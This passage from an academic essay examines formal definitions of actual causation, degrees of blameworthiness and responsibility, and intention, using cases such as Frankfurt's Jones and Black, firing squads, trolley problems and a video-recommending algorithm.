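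AC1 holds because Suzy threw and the bottle shattered. AC2 holds because of the last row, and AC3 holds because her throw is a single event. Without AC3, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, the combination of dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that rejects every woman who applies for a loan and checks only men's credit. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and rejected her anyway. If her credit had been good, the bank would still have rejected her without checking it. So neither her gender nor her credit is a but-for cause. But if we hold fixed the fact that Alice never failed a credit check, she would have got the loan as a man. Her gender is therefore an actual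 cause of the rejection, and her credit is not.

Suppose two assassins shoot a victim through the heart at the same moment, and either bullet would have been enough to kill. Neither shot meets AC2 alone, since the victim would still die from the other. The two shots together do meet it, so under the definition the pair is the cause and each shot is only "part of a cause". Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, describe the same result for a forest fire when an arsonist's match and a lightning strike would each have been enough to start it.

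The verdict also depends on the variables in the model. If one assassin is slightly faster, only the faster one kills the victim, but a model with variables only for the two shots and the death treats the assassins alike. Beckers distinguishes them by adding variables for whether each bullet hits, where the second bullet hits only if the first does not. If we hold fixed that the second bullet missed, the victim would have survived without the first shot, so the first shot is an actual cause. Liu and Belle complain that adding variables for which event produced the result comes close to cheating, because the modeller writes the answer into the equations. The complaint is weaker when an investigator can check the added fact, such as whether a bullet hit.

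### Causation and the intervention test

*Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) points out that Halpern and Pearl's proposals define causation for one particular value of the outside factors. We may not be able to tell from interventional probabilities what that value was or what it would have led to under another action.

In the coin models, if the agent chose A = 1 and the harm occurred, the choice was a but-for cause of the harm, and therefore an actual cause, in model 2 but not in model 1. The two models agree on the results of every intervention, so causation fails the intervention test. Suzy's case doesn't show this because every intervention in it has a certain result. For example, if an experimenter kept both children from throwing, the bottle would stay intact every time.

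For an agent with two actions, the probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that the act was a but-for cause of the harm, given that both the act and the harm occurred. A but-for cause that is a single event also meets AC1 to AC3, so the probability that the act was an actual cause is at least PN, and it can be much higher. Suzy's throw has a PN of 0 because the bottle would have shattered anyway, but the probability that her throw was an actual cause is 1.

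The formula for Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness, δ, subtracts one interventional probability from another, and nothing in the full formula refers to actual causation. Urbaniak and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they describe δ as the expectation of an actual-causation quantity over an epistemic state. If Suzy knows that Billy would throw, her throw causes the bottle to shatter in every setting she considers possible, so the average of the causation verdicts is 1, but her δ is 0. In coin model 2, choosing A = 1 causes the harm on half of the tosses, so the average is 0.5, and δ is again 0.

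Their description does fit Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, which averages a measure of responsibility based on causation. It also fits Pearl's probability of actual causation, which is the probability, given the evidence, of the settings in which one event caused another. Urbaniak and colleagues explain it with Pearl's example of a desert traveller with two enemies. One puts cyanide in the traveller's canteen, and the other shoots the canteen and empties it. The traveller dies of cyanide if they drank before the shot, and of thirst if they didn't. If a toxicologist finds cyanide in the body, the probability that the poisoner caused the death is 1 and the probability that the shooter did is 0. If there is no cyanide, these are reversed. If each enemy was sure what the other would do, δ is 0 for both, whatever the toxicologist finds.

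### Jones, Black and the army

Harry Frankfurt's 1969 example challenges the principle that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version, Black wants Jones to kill Smith. Black waits to see whether Jones poisons Smith's drink. If Jones does not, Black will give him a loaded gun and persuade him to shoot Smith. Jones poisons the drink and Smith dies, so Black does not intervene.

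The causal structure is the same as in the case of the bottle, with Jones's poison in place of Suzy's rock and Black's plan in place of Billy's. Holding fixed that Black did not persuade Jones, Smith would have lived without the poison, so the poisoning is an actual cause of his death. The degree of blameworthiness depends on how likely Black was to succeed. If the poison is certain to work and there are no costs, the scores are:

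| Probability that Black would succeed | Probability of death if Jones poisons Smith | Probability of death if he does not | Jones's blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A rule that blames people only if they could have guaranteed prevention is more lenient still. Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, build a logic on the principle that Frankfurt challenged. They define a person or group as blamable for an outcome if it occurred and they had a strategy that would have prevented it. Their example is a grandfather in California who left a gun where a four-year-old boy found it and accidentally shot his cousin. The grandfather is blamable because locking the gun away would have guaranteed her safety. If Black has a 0.7 chance of success, Jones cannot guarantee prevention, so he is not blamable at all, even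 though his δ is 0.3.

Whether a score of 0 for a poisoner is a reason to reject the formula depends largely on whose probabilities one uses. In many versions of the story, Jones does not know about Black and so believes, as Beckers notes, that Smith's death depends entirely on the poison. His δ is then 1 under his own beliefs, and also under reasonable ones if he had no reason to suspect Black. The low scores apply when Jones knows, or ought to know, that Black stands ready.

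Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept the low scores and defend them with a case they consider more realistic. Jones votes for Smith in an election, and the army will declare Smith the winner if he loses. If the army is certain to succeed, they think it reasonable to say that Jones is not blameworthy at all for Smith's victory. They add that nobody could be certain of this. If the army's success is only highly probable, Jones's degree of blameworthiness is low but not 0.

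The election example favours Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, however, because voting for a candidate is usually permissible and one vote seldom decides an election, so we might excuse Jones even if there were no army. But if Jones poisoned Smith, many people would blame him for the death whether or not Black was waiting. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner can reply that δ is only one component, and that Jones also caused the death and intended it. But they also say that Jones's moral responsibility rises as Black becomes less likely to succeed, so they do think Black's readiness partly excuses Jones.

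Describing the outcome more narrowly changes the score. If the outcome is "Smith dies of poison", δ is 1 however reliable Black is. A prosecutor could therefore charge Jones with the poisoning, but this does not answer the original question of how blameworthy he is for Smith's death.

### When everyone expects the others to shoot

In Frankfurt's case, there is at least someone else to blame, since Black was willing to have Smith killed. Beckers strengthens the objection with cases where the backups are agents in the same position. Suppose each of two assassins is sure that the other will shoot. Each then believes the victim will die anyway, so δ is 0 for both. If both shoot and the victim dies, neither is blameworthy for the death. The same is true of a highly trained firing squad in which all ten members have live bullets. Beckers calls this result unacceptable. He notes that the philosophers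 Fischer and Ravizza reach the same conclusion about an agent who chooses to cause an outcome while knowing it will happen regardless.

A marksman's score can be negligible even if he is not certain that the others will kill the prisoner, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's reply about the army, that certainty is unreasonable, does not help much here. Suppose a marksman is sure to kill the prisoner if he shoots, and thinks each of the other nine has an independent 90% chance of doing so. The chance that all nine fail is 0.1⁹, so δ for shooting rather than refusing is one in a billion.

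The futility of refusing to shoot is a poor reason to think that nobody is to blame for the prisoner's death. Every marksman can give the same excuse, that refusing would not have helped, yet the prisoner is dead only because people chose to shoot.

### The probability of causing the outcome

As Beckers restates the definition in Braham and van Hees's *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2012), agents are responsible for an outcome if their action caused it and some other action would have had a lower probability of *causing* it. Suppose two assassins shoot a victim, each sure that the other will shoot. Neither can make the victim's death less likely, but each can avoid causing it by refusing to shoot, so both are responsible under this definition.

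This requires a definition of causation on which each of two simultaneous shots is a cause. Braham and van Hees use the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). A set of actual events is sufficient for an outcome if it guarantees the outcome whatever values the other variables take. An event is a cause if it belongs to a sufficient set that would not be sufficient without it. One assassin's shot is a sufficient set by itself, and removing it leaves the empty set, which does not guarantee the death, so the shot is a cause. The same is true of the other shot.

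Their version covers only direct causation and describes people by their strategies instead of their actions. In Frankfurt's case, Black's strategy of stepping in if necessary is sufficient for Smith's death, so Black counts as a cause even though he only watched. Beckers finds this absurd. Allowing chains of direct causes solves this problem but creates another. Suppose the faster of two assassins does not shoot, and the slower one kills the victim. Because the first assassin does not shoot, his bullet does not hit, which allows the second bullet to hit and kill. Each link counts as direct causation, so the first assassin's failure to shoot counts as a cause of death.

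Beckers therefore adds a condition and calls the result *counterfactual NESS*, or CNESS. The candidate cause must have an alternative that would not have caused the outcome along the same chain or through any subset of its variables. The first assassin's alternative was to shoot, which would have caused the death through the first bullet. That bullet is a variable in the chain, so the failure to shoot is not a CNESS cause.

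Beckers argues that minimising the probability of causing an outcome is the wrong aim, even with a better definition of causation. In his example, a bomb has two switches and three detonators. Detonator 1 works if only switch 1 is on, detonator 2 if only switch 2 is on, and detonator 3 whenever switch 1 is on. The bomb therefore explodes if at least one switch is on. An assassin controls switch 2 and reasonably believes that a second assassin has a 0.6 chance of turning on switch 1.

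| Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Working detonators | Does the position of switch 2 cause an explosion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| off (0.4) | on | 2 | yes |
| on (0.6) | on | 3 | no |
| off (0.4) | off | none | no explosion |
| on (0.6) | off | 1 and 3 | yes |

In the last row, leaving switch 2 off activates detonator 1. Detonator 3 would have set off the bomb anyway, so there are two simultaneous causes, like the two shots. Beckers checks that NESS, CNESS and the Halpern–Pearl definition all give the verdicts in the table.

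The assassin turns on switch 2, and the other switch stays off. Turning on switch 2 raises the probability of an explosion from 0.6 to 1, and without it there would have been no explosion. But it lowers the probability of *causing* an explosion from 0.6 to 0.4. Under Braham and van Hees's definition, the assassin is not responsible, because leaving switch 2 off would have been more likely to cause an explosion.

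A defender of Braham and van Hees could deny that leaving a switch off causes an explosion when doing so activates a redundant detonator. The probability of causing the explosion would then be 0.4 with the switch on and 0 with it off, so the assassin would be responsible. But on their account, removing detonator 1 would also make the assassin responsible, even though the bomb would still explode in exactly the same situations. It is hard to see why that detonator should determine whether someone who guaranteed an explosion is responsible for it.

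### Putting the outcome first

Beckers concludes that the probability of the outcome should come first, and the probability of causing it should only break ties. On his definition, an agent who did a is responsible for an outcome if a was a CNESS cause of it and the agent believed that some alternative a' met one of two conditions:

- The outcome was more probable under a than under a'.
- The outcome was equally probable under both, but a was more likely to cause it.

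The first condition makes the bomber responsible, since 1 is greater than 0.6. The tie-break makes members of the firing squad responsible if they are certain that the others will shoot. It also makes Jones responsible if he knows that Black is certain to succeed, because poisoning Smith causes his death and refraining would not.

Beckers's dispute with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner is partly about words. Beckers uses "responsible" to mean something weaker than "blameworthy", and leaves costs and the value of the outcome for a later account of blame. But they also disagree on substance, about whether it should count in an agent's favour that a backup was certain to produce the outcome anyway.

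Beckers also defines a *degree of responsibility*. Among the actions that make the outcome least probable, one takes the action a'' that is least likely to cause it. If the agent is responsible at all, the degree is

d = [Pr(outcome under a) − Pr(outcome under a'')] + α × max(0, Pr(a causes it) − Pr(a'' causes it)).

The first term is δ relative to a'', and α determines how much the probability of causing the outcome matters. The table uses α = 0.5.

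| Case | Change in the probability of the outcome | Change in the probability of causing it | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, no Black | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Jones, Black succeeds with probability 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Jones, Black certain to succeed | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Marksman, certain that others will kill | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bomber | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

Black's presence still reduces Jones's degree of responsibility, but never below α. Beckers gives no value for α, so the measure has the same weakness as the cost weight N. The marksman is more responsible than the bomber if α = 0.5, but less responsible if α = 0.3.

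Beckers cites a psychological study by Kirfel and Lagnado in support of his measure. When either of two people's actions is enough for an outcome, participants hold the person who acted as usual more responsible than the one who acted out of character. When the outcome requires both actions, they hold the one who acted out of character more responsible. Suppose one assassin nearly always shoots and the other almost never does, and either bullet would kill. The reliable assassin expects to determine whether the victim dies, while the reluctant one expects the victim to die anyway. The reliable one therefore has the higher degree of responsibility, which fits the findings. But both assassins are equally likely to cause the death if they shoot, so the difference between them comes entirely from the first term. The study therefore supports δ as much as it supports Beckers's addition to it.

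Giving the outcome strict priority also makes responsibility change abruptly. Suppose a marksman's shot will kill a prisoner with probability 0.999, and a replacement will shoot if the marksman refuses. If the replacement is equally accurate, the tie-break makes the marksman responsible for the death. If the replacement never misses, shooting lowers the probability of death by 0.001 and the marksman is not responsible. It seems wrong for so small a difference to decide whether the marksman is responsible. A definition that weighed the probability of the death against the probability of causing it would avoid this, but it would need a rule for how much extra risk to the victim is worth accepting to avoid causing the death oneself.

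### Disputes about the definition of causation

Beckers uses CNESS instead of the Halpern–Pearl definition because of two counterexamples. The first adapts one of Halpern and Pearl's examples. A prisoner can die in two ways: A loads B's gun and B fires it, or C loads and fires his own gun. A loads B's gun, but B does not shoot, and C shoots the prisoner. Halpern and Pearl say that A's loading the gun was not a cause of the death, and their definition gives the same result.

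Now suppose that C shoots only if B does not. If A had not loaded the gun and B had fired it, the prisoner would have lived, because the gun would have been empty and C would have held his fire. If A alone had acted differently, C would still have shot the prisoner, and if B alone had, B would have killed him with the loaded gun. A's loading and B's not shooting therefore form a minimal pair that meets AC2, which makes A's loading part of a cause. Beckers thinks this is a mistake, because nobody used the gun that A loaded. On the NESS and CNESS definitions, loading the gun could contribute to the death only together with B's shooting, which did not happen.

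A's act is only part of a cause, but so is each shot when two assassins fire at once. Anyone who doesn't count parts of causes as causes has to say that neither assassin caused the death.

The other counterexample comes from Rosenberg and Glymour. A gang leader orders an obedient gang to join him in a murder, and they all shoot the victim at the same time. Any one of the shots would have been fatal. The leader's decision is a but-for cause, since without it nobody would have fired. A gang member's shot is not a but-for cause, and it cannot be part of a larger minimal cause either, because the leader's decision meets AC2 on its own. So only the leader's decision counts as a cause, a result that Rosenberg and Glymour call "morally intolerable". On the CNESS definition, each member's shot is a cause too.

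These objections do not affect the degree of blameworthiness, and the rest of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's framework would work with a rival definition of causation. But the obedient gang shows that a bad definition of causation can make the problem of a low δ worse. A gang member who knows that the leader will shoot has a δ of 0 and, on the Halpern–Pearl definition, did not cause the death, so only intention would connect the member to the murder.

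No replacement has settled the matter. *Counterfactual Spaces* describes a continuing series of proposals and counterexamples, and notes that some authors now prefer to accept several concepts of actual causation. In *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, Beckers (2026) examines seven definitions that Holger Andreas and Mario Günther published in seven papers. He argues that they changed their minds about what distinguishes a case like Suzy and Billy's from one in which a switch only selects the route to the same result. They also changed their verdicts on several variants, although they had presented such verdicts as evidence for their definitions.

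Urbaniak and colleagues try to replace the yes-or-no verdict with a degree. Condition AC2 requires only that the outcome depend on the act when *some* set of facts is held fixed, whereas they average over many such sets. In the case of the desert traveller, the enemy whose method killed him scores 1/3, and the other scores 5/24 rather than zero. They then suppose that the poison kills only 10% of those who drink it, but that it did kill the traveller. The poisoner's score falls from 1/3 to 5/24, and they think it should fall because the poison was unreliable. But the evidence already establishes that the poison worked, so the calculation doesn't use the 10% figure. By their own account, the score falls because the new model contains an extra variable, which gives more sets to average over. A poison that killed 90% of people would get the same 5/24. By contrast, if the poisoner had acted alone,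 δ would have been 0.1 for the weaker poison and 0.9 for the stronger one.

### Which conditions need counterfactuals

The first of Beckers's two conditions on alternatives passes the intervention test because, like δ, it compares interventional probabilities. Naumov and Tao's requirement that some strategy would have prevented the outcome also passes, because a strategy that prevents the outcome in every possible case would have prevented it in the actual case, whatever the hidden factors were.

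The requirement that the act caused the outcome fails the test, whichever of these definitions one uses. The NESS test concerns what actual events were sufficient for, but this depends on the hidden factors, so the test does not avoid counterfactuals. In coin model 2, if the coin shows 0, choosing A = 1 is a NESS cause of the harm because it is sufficient for the harm and a necessary part of the sufficient set. The choice is not a NESS cause in model 1, where the harm occurs only when the coin shows 1, which guarantees the harm whatever the agent chooses.

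Andreas and Günther contrast accounts based on sufficiency, and more recently on "factual difference-making", with counterfactual ones. To test for factual difference-making, one starts with a description that leaves open whether the cause and the effect occurred, supposes that the cause did, and checks whether the effect follows. Beckers proves that, in every causal model their framework allows, their latest definition is equivalent to one of their sufficiency definitions and to a counterfactual definition based on what would happen without the cause. Rewording the definition therefore does not remove the need to know the particular case.

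Comparing how likely two actions are to cause an outcome can also require counterfactuals. Suppose an assassin is sure that a second assassin will shoot, and an unseen fair coin represents the hidden factors. In one model, the coin determines whether the victim's armour stops both bullets or neither. In the other, it determines which assassin has the only working bullet. If the second assassin has it, the first one's harmless shot warns the victim, who ducks.

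| | Armour model | Warning model |
|---|---|---|
| Victim dies if both shoot | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Victim dies if only the first shoots | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Victim dies if only the second shoots | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Victim dies if neither shoots | 0 | 0 |
| First assassin causes the death by shooting | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First assassin causes the death by not shooting | 0 | 0.5 |

Every experiment on the two assassins has the same results in both models, and δ is 0 in both. The last row differs because, in the warning model, not shooting can remove the warning that would have saved the victim. Suppose the first assassin shoots and the victim dies. In the armour model, this assassin is responsible under both Braham and van Hees's definition and Beckers's tie-break, because not shooting could not have caused the death. In the warning model, the assassin is not responsible under either, because both options were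 equally likely to cause the death.

The difference arises only because two shots can each count as a cause of the same death. If only but-for causes count and the agent has two actions, the act causes the harm with probability n, the probability that the harm occurs only under the act. The alternative would cause it with probability v, the probability that the harm occurs only under the alternative. Since n − v = p − q, comparing the probabilities of causing the harm is the same as comparing the probabilities of the harm. Braham and van Hees's condition would then pass the intervention test, but it would no longer make the firing squad responsible.

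Another way to avoid counterfactuals is to define causation itself by probabilities. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a theory by the philosopher Peter Vallentyne, in which an act causes an outcome if it makes the outcome more likely. This definition passes the intervention test, but it gives the wrong answer whenever the backup is certain. If Billy is sure to throw when Suzy doesn't, her throw does not make the bottle more likely to shatter, so by this definition she did not break it.

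## What the agent intended

By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, an agent who pulls the trolley lever is fully blameworthy for the death of the man on the side track, even though the agent was trying to save the five. To account for the agent's aim, they define intending an act separately from intending an outcome. A surgeon, for example, may intend to operate without intending that the patient die.

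Intention has no generally accepted formal definition. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports that Shoham and Leyton-Brown, in their textbook on multiagent systems, call the attempt to find one the road to hell.

### Intended acts

On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, an agent intended an act if the agent performed it, at least one other act was available, and none of the available acts had a higher expected utility. The expected utility of act a is

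EU(a) = Σ Pr([A←a]w) × u(w), summed over all worlds w.

Each probability in this sum concerns what would follow from a single act, so experiments could estimate all of them. Observation can establish whether the agent performed the act. The definition therefore passes the intervention test.

Intention requires that another act was available, so movements during an epileptic seizure are not intended. In an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, a climber realizes he could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion, and the thought upsets him so much that he lets go by accident. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that he had no alternative at that moment, so he did not intend to let go. If someone acts with a gun to their head, they meet this requirement only if the judge counts refusing and being shot as an available act.

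The requirement about utility covers a case from Roderick Chisholm. A man driving to his uncle's house to kill him becomes so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The driver had no reason to think the pedestrian was his uncle and would have preferred not to hit anyone, so he did not intend to run him over.

This requirement works less well for people who knowingly choose something they consider worse. If a smoker thinks it would be better to refuse a cigarette but deliberately lights it, the definition implies that the smoker did not intend to smoke. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, calls utility maximisation a strong assumption because people's rationality may be limited.

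### Intending to affect an outcome

If someone acts for the sake of an outcome, guaranteeing that outcome in advance should remove the motive for the act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner turn this idea into a definition. Suppose the agent did a. For an alternative a' and a set S of outcome variables, let V(a', S) be the expected utility of doing a' while the variables in S take the values they would have had under a. This is a nested counterfactual, like the cost of an action. The agent intends to affect an outcome variable by doing a if the variable belongs to some set S that meets two conditions:

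- V(a', S) is at least EU(a) for some alternative a' in a chosen *reference set*.
- If one removes any variables from S, this is no longer true.

In their main example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus is about to have lunch with Sibella. Rufus stands between Louis and an inheritance. Louis assigns a utility of 100 to Rufus's death, 0 to Sibella's death and −200 to going to jail. If the chance of jail is 0.1, planting the bomb has an expected utility of 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 80.

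In a second version, Louis wants both of them dead and each death is worth 50, so planting the bomb is again worth 80. The table gives the expected utility of *not* planting the bomb when some outcomes are held fixed as if he had planted it.

| Outcomes fixed | Only Rufus's death has value (100) | Each death has value (50) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Rufus's death | 100 | 50 |
| Sibella's death | 0 | 50 |
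| Both deaths | 100 | 100 |

In the first version, fixing Rufus's death is enough to make not planting the bomb better than planting it. Louis therefore intends to affect whether Rufus dies. Fixing both deaths would also remove his motive, but fixing Sibella's is unnecessary, so he does not intend to affect whether she dies.

In the second version, Louis still has a reason to plant the bomb if one death is fixed, because 50 is less than 80. He loses that reason only if both deaths are fixed, so he intends to affect both. A test that fixed one outcome at a time would wrongly imply that he intended neither.

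The risk of jail has an odd effect on these results. If the risk were 0.3, planting the bomb in the second version would be worth only 40, and fixing either death would be enough to stop Louis. He would then intend to affect Rufus's death and Sibella's death individually, but not as a pair.

### Choosing the reference set

Louis has only one alternative, so his reference set is obvious. When an agent has several alternatives, what the agent intends can depend on which of them the judge includes in the set.

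Suppose an agent can save Tom and Jim, save George, or do nothing. Each life saved is worth 10, and either rescue has an overhead of 1. Saving Tom and Jim would also ruin the agent's new shoes, at a loss of 10.5. The expected utilities are 8.5 for saving Tom and Jim, 9 for saving George and 0 for doing nothing, so the agent saves George. The table shows what the other two actions would be worth if some of the effects of saving George were held fixed.

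| Outcomes fixed | Doing nothing | Saving Tom and Jim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.5 |
| George lives | 10 | 18.5 |
| The shoes stay intact | 0 | 19 |

If the reference set contains only doing nothing, the agent intends to save George but not to protect the shoes. If it includes saving Tom and Jim, the agent intends both, because 19 is more than 9. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer the second result, since the agent let two people die partly to protect the shoes. They suggest the reference set may need to include what society regards as the moral choice.

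Including every alternative does not always work either. Daniel, a philanthropist, can fund a programme that supports 5 schools and 4 clinics or one that supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and either programme has an overhead of 1. He chooses the first, which is worth 5 + 4 − 1 = 8. If 5 schools were supported whatever he chose, the second programme would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, and he would choose it instead. Fixing the number of clinics at 4 would not change his choice. With all alternatives in the reference set, he therefore counts as intending to support schools but not clinics, although he cares equally about both. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, he counts as intending to support both.

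Intention depends partly on the judge's point of view because of the reference set, so two people could agree on everything Daniel believes and wants and still disagree about what he intended. This is less strange if we think of an intention as an answer to the question "why this rather than that?" Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, and turns down one that pays the same and pleases his parents. It seems right to say that he intends to earn the money and impress his girlfriend when the alternative is not working, and that he intends only to impress her when the alternative is the other job.

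George's case is harder to defend this way. If the judge must decide which alternative was morally required before deciding what the agent intended, they cannot use the intention as independent evidence in the moral judgement.

### Means, side effects and the choice of variables

In a variant of the trolley problem called the *loop*, the side track rejoins the main track before the five people, so the trolley will kill them unless it hits the man on the side track, whose body will stop it. People generally consider pulling the lever less permissible here than in the ordinary trolley problem, although it saves and kills the same number of people in both cases.

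Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use three outcome variables: whether the trolley hits the man, whether he dies, and whether the trolley stops in time. Hitting the man both kills him and stops the trolley in time. If each death has a utility of −1, pulling the lever has a utility of −1 and not pulling it has a utility of −5.

| Outcome fixed | What happens if the agent does not pull | Utility |
|---|---|---|
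| The trolley hits the man | He dies and the trolley stops | −1 |
| The trolley stops | Nobody dies | 0 |
| The man dies | All six die | −6 |

The agent therefore intends to hit the man and stop the trolley, but not to kill him. In the ordinary trolley problem, the agent does not even intend to hit him.

If the model leaves out the variable for being hit and makes the man's death the cause of the trolley's stopping, the result changes. Fixing the death in this model stops the trolley, so not pulling the lever is worth −1 and the agent intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think this simpler model suits someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

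The definition can thus treat two events differently even when they always occur together. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) faults any logic of intention in which people who intend one thing must also intend anything necessarily equivalent to it. The loop model avoids this fault because the agent intends only that the trolley hits the man, even though he dies if and only if it hits him. The drawback is that the definition can fail to count a death as intended if the model includes a separate variable for its cause.

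The choice of variables can also hide an ordinary motive. In an example suggested by Sander Beckers, a student studies to get good grades, which will lead to a job. The grades and the job are each worth 10 and studying takes away 1, so studying is worth 19 in total. If good grades were guaranteed, the job would follow and not studying would be worth 20. If only the job were guaranteed, not studying would be worth 10. The student therefore intends to get good grades but not the job, although the job is half of what makes studying worthwhile. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by adding a variable for the student's sense of accomplishment. If the 10 units come from this feeling rather than from the grades, removing the motive requires guaranteeing both the feeling and the job, so the student intends both.

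Ashton applies the definition to a Law Commission example in which a plane's owner puts a bomb on board to collect the insurance. Suppose the payout is worth 100, the deaths of the passengers and crew −10, and going shopping instead 1. Planting the bomb is then worth 90. Shopping would be worth 101 if the owner still received the payout, 91 if the plane exploded anyway with the same payout and deaths, and −9 if the people on board died but the owner got no money. Shopping is better than planting the bomb in the first two cases but not the third, so the owner intends the payout and the explosion but not the deaths.

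English law does not let the owner escape a murder charge on this ground. A jury may find *oblique intent* if death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and the defendant knew it. In the formal version Ashton proposes, an agent who intends some other outcome obliquely intends a side effect if its probability exceeds a threshold, either given the act alone or given that the act achieves the intended outcome. If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, the probability of the deaths is 0.015 given the act alone but 1 given that the insurance pays, so the owner still obliquely intends them.

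Both of Ashton's probabilities concern a single act, so calculating them requires only interventions, not the agent's utilities. But relying on them alone could also lead us to condemn a surgeon who performs a desperate operation that will almost certainly fail. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), also by Ashton, recommends an exception for results the agent was trying to avoid.

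### When intention needs counterfactuals

Whether an agent intends to affect an outcome can depend on more than the effects of interventions. Suppose a host is deciding whether to invite Karl to dinner. If the host invites him, Karl comes half the time, and Rita, who dislikes him, stays away. Otherwise, Karl never comes, but Rita drops by half the time. The host values Karl's company at 4 and is indifferent to Rita's, but if both came, their quarrel would have a utility of −10. The trouble of inviting Karl has a cost of 1.

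Let K be 1 if Karl comes and R be 1 if Rita comes. Let U be an unseen fair coin toss that stands for the hidden factors. The utility is 4K − 10KR, minus 1 if the host sends the invitation.

- If the host invites Karl, R = 0. In model 1, K = U, and in model 2, K = 1 − U.
- If the host does not invite Karl, K = 0 and R = U in both models.

Every intervention has the same results in both models. With an invitation, Karl comes half the time and Rita never does. Without one, Rita comes half the time and Karl never does. Making one guest come or stay away does not change how often the other comes. An experimenter can never see, for the same evening, both whether Karl would accept an invitation and whether Rita would come without one.

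Inviting Karl has an expected utility of 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1. The table shows the expected utility of not inviting him if we hold some of the invitation's effects fixed.

| Outcomes fixed | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Whether Rita comes | 0 | 0 |
| Whether Karl comes | −3 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

In model 1, Karl would accept on exactly the evenings when Rita would otherwise come. If he came on those evenings without an invitation, the two would quarrel every time, and the expected utility would be 0.5 × (4 − 10) = −3. The host can therefore do without the invitation only if both guests' behaviour is fixed, so the host intends to affect both K and R. In model 2, the two would come on different evenings, so fixing Karl's visits is enough and the host does not intend to affect R. Because the definition of intending to affect an outcome gives different answers in the two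 models, it fails the intervention test.

The result in this example makes some sense, because in model 1 keeping Rita away is part of the reason for sending an invitation instead of hoping that Karl will turn up by himself. But the definition uses the host's own beliefs, so it requires the host to have an opinion about the probability j that Karl would accept an invitation *and* Rita would come if none were sent. If Karl's visits are held fixed, not inviting him is worth 2 − 10j, so the host intends to affect R if j is greater than 0.1. Even with the results of every experiment, the host would know only that j lies between 0 and 0.5. A host who has never thought about j may have no definite intention about Rita.

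Interventions are enough under the same conditions as for cost. The trolley examples meet them because the act gives the outcomes the same values in every causal setting. Louis's case meets them because the utility adds separate terms for the deaths and jail, and fixing the deaths does not affect whether he goes to jail. Interventions are also enough if the unknown probability could not change the verdict. If the quarrel between Karl and Rita had a utility of only −2, fixing Karl's visits would be worth 2 − 2j, which is at least 1 for every possible j.

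Another option is to assume that what would happen to one variable under a is independent of what would happen to the others under a'. In the dinner example, j would then be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the host would intend to affect R. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) explains that statisticians often rely on this assumption to calculate nested counterfactuals from experimental results, but that no study can verify it, because it concerns what would happen under two incompatible actions.

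Even this kind of independence may not be enough if the act changes an intermediate variable that influences both the fixed outcomes and the remaining ones. The calculation must then use that variable's value under a for one purpose and its value under a' for another. Statisticians call such a variable a "recanting witness", a term that *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) also uses.

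### Intending a particular outcome

Knowing which variables an agent intends to affect does not reveal which values the agent wants them to have. Suppose a doctor removes part of a lung from a cancer patient who would otherwise die, and the patient dies from the operation. The doctor intended to affect whether the patient lived but did not intend the death.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore say that an agent intends to *bring about* a value of a variable if the agent intends to affect that variable, considers the value possible under the act, and expects none of the variable's other possible values to be better. So the doctor intends the patient to survive, even if the chance of survival is small. Ashton points out that an agent can intend an outcome that does not occur, which fits the legal practice of punishing failed attempts.

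Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that this sometimes departs from ordinary language. If a cancer operation has a 30% chance of success, one would normally say that the doctor hopes, rather than intends, to cure the patient. They also suggest that one might count all reasonably good outcomes as intended, since people may be content with less than the best result, such as a smaller lottery prize or a ten-year remission.

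Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, object that the definition can imply that agents intend outcomes they cannot influence, and that it can leave out the outcomes that were their reason for acting. They illustrate both problems with an algorithm that recommends videos and gets utility when the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, whatever the algorithm recommends.

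Suppose the user falls asleep 10% of the time, which is worth 5 to the algorithm because the app runs all night, while ordinary watching is worth 1. The algorithm recommends addictive videos, which the user always watches when awake. Its alternative is to recommend something the user would ignore. If a single variable records whether the user ignores the video, watches it or falls asleep, the algorithm intends to affect this variable. The best possible value is "asleep", so the definition implies that the algorithm intends the user to fall asleep and does not intend the user to watch.

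Counting all reasonably good outcomes would add ordinary watching but would not remove sleep. Using separate variables for watching and sleeping gives the right result, because the user sleeps equally often under either recommendation. But the answer then depends on the modeller's choice of variables, as it does in the loop.

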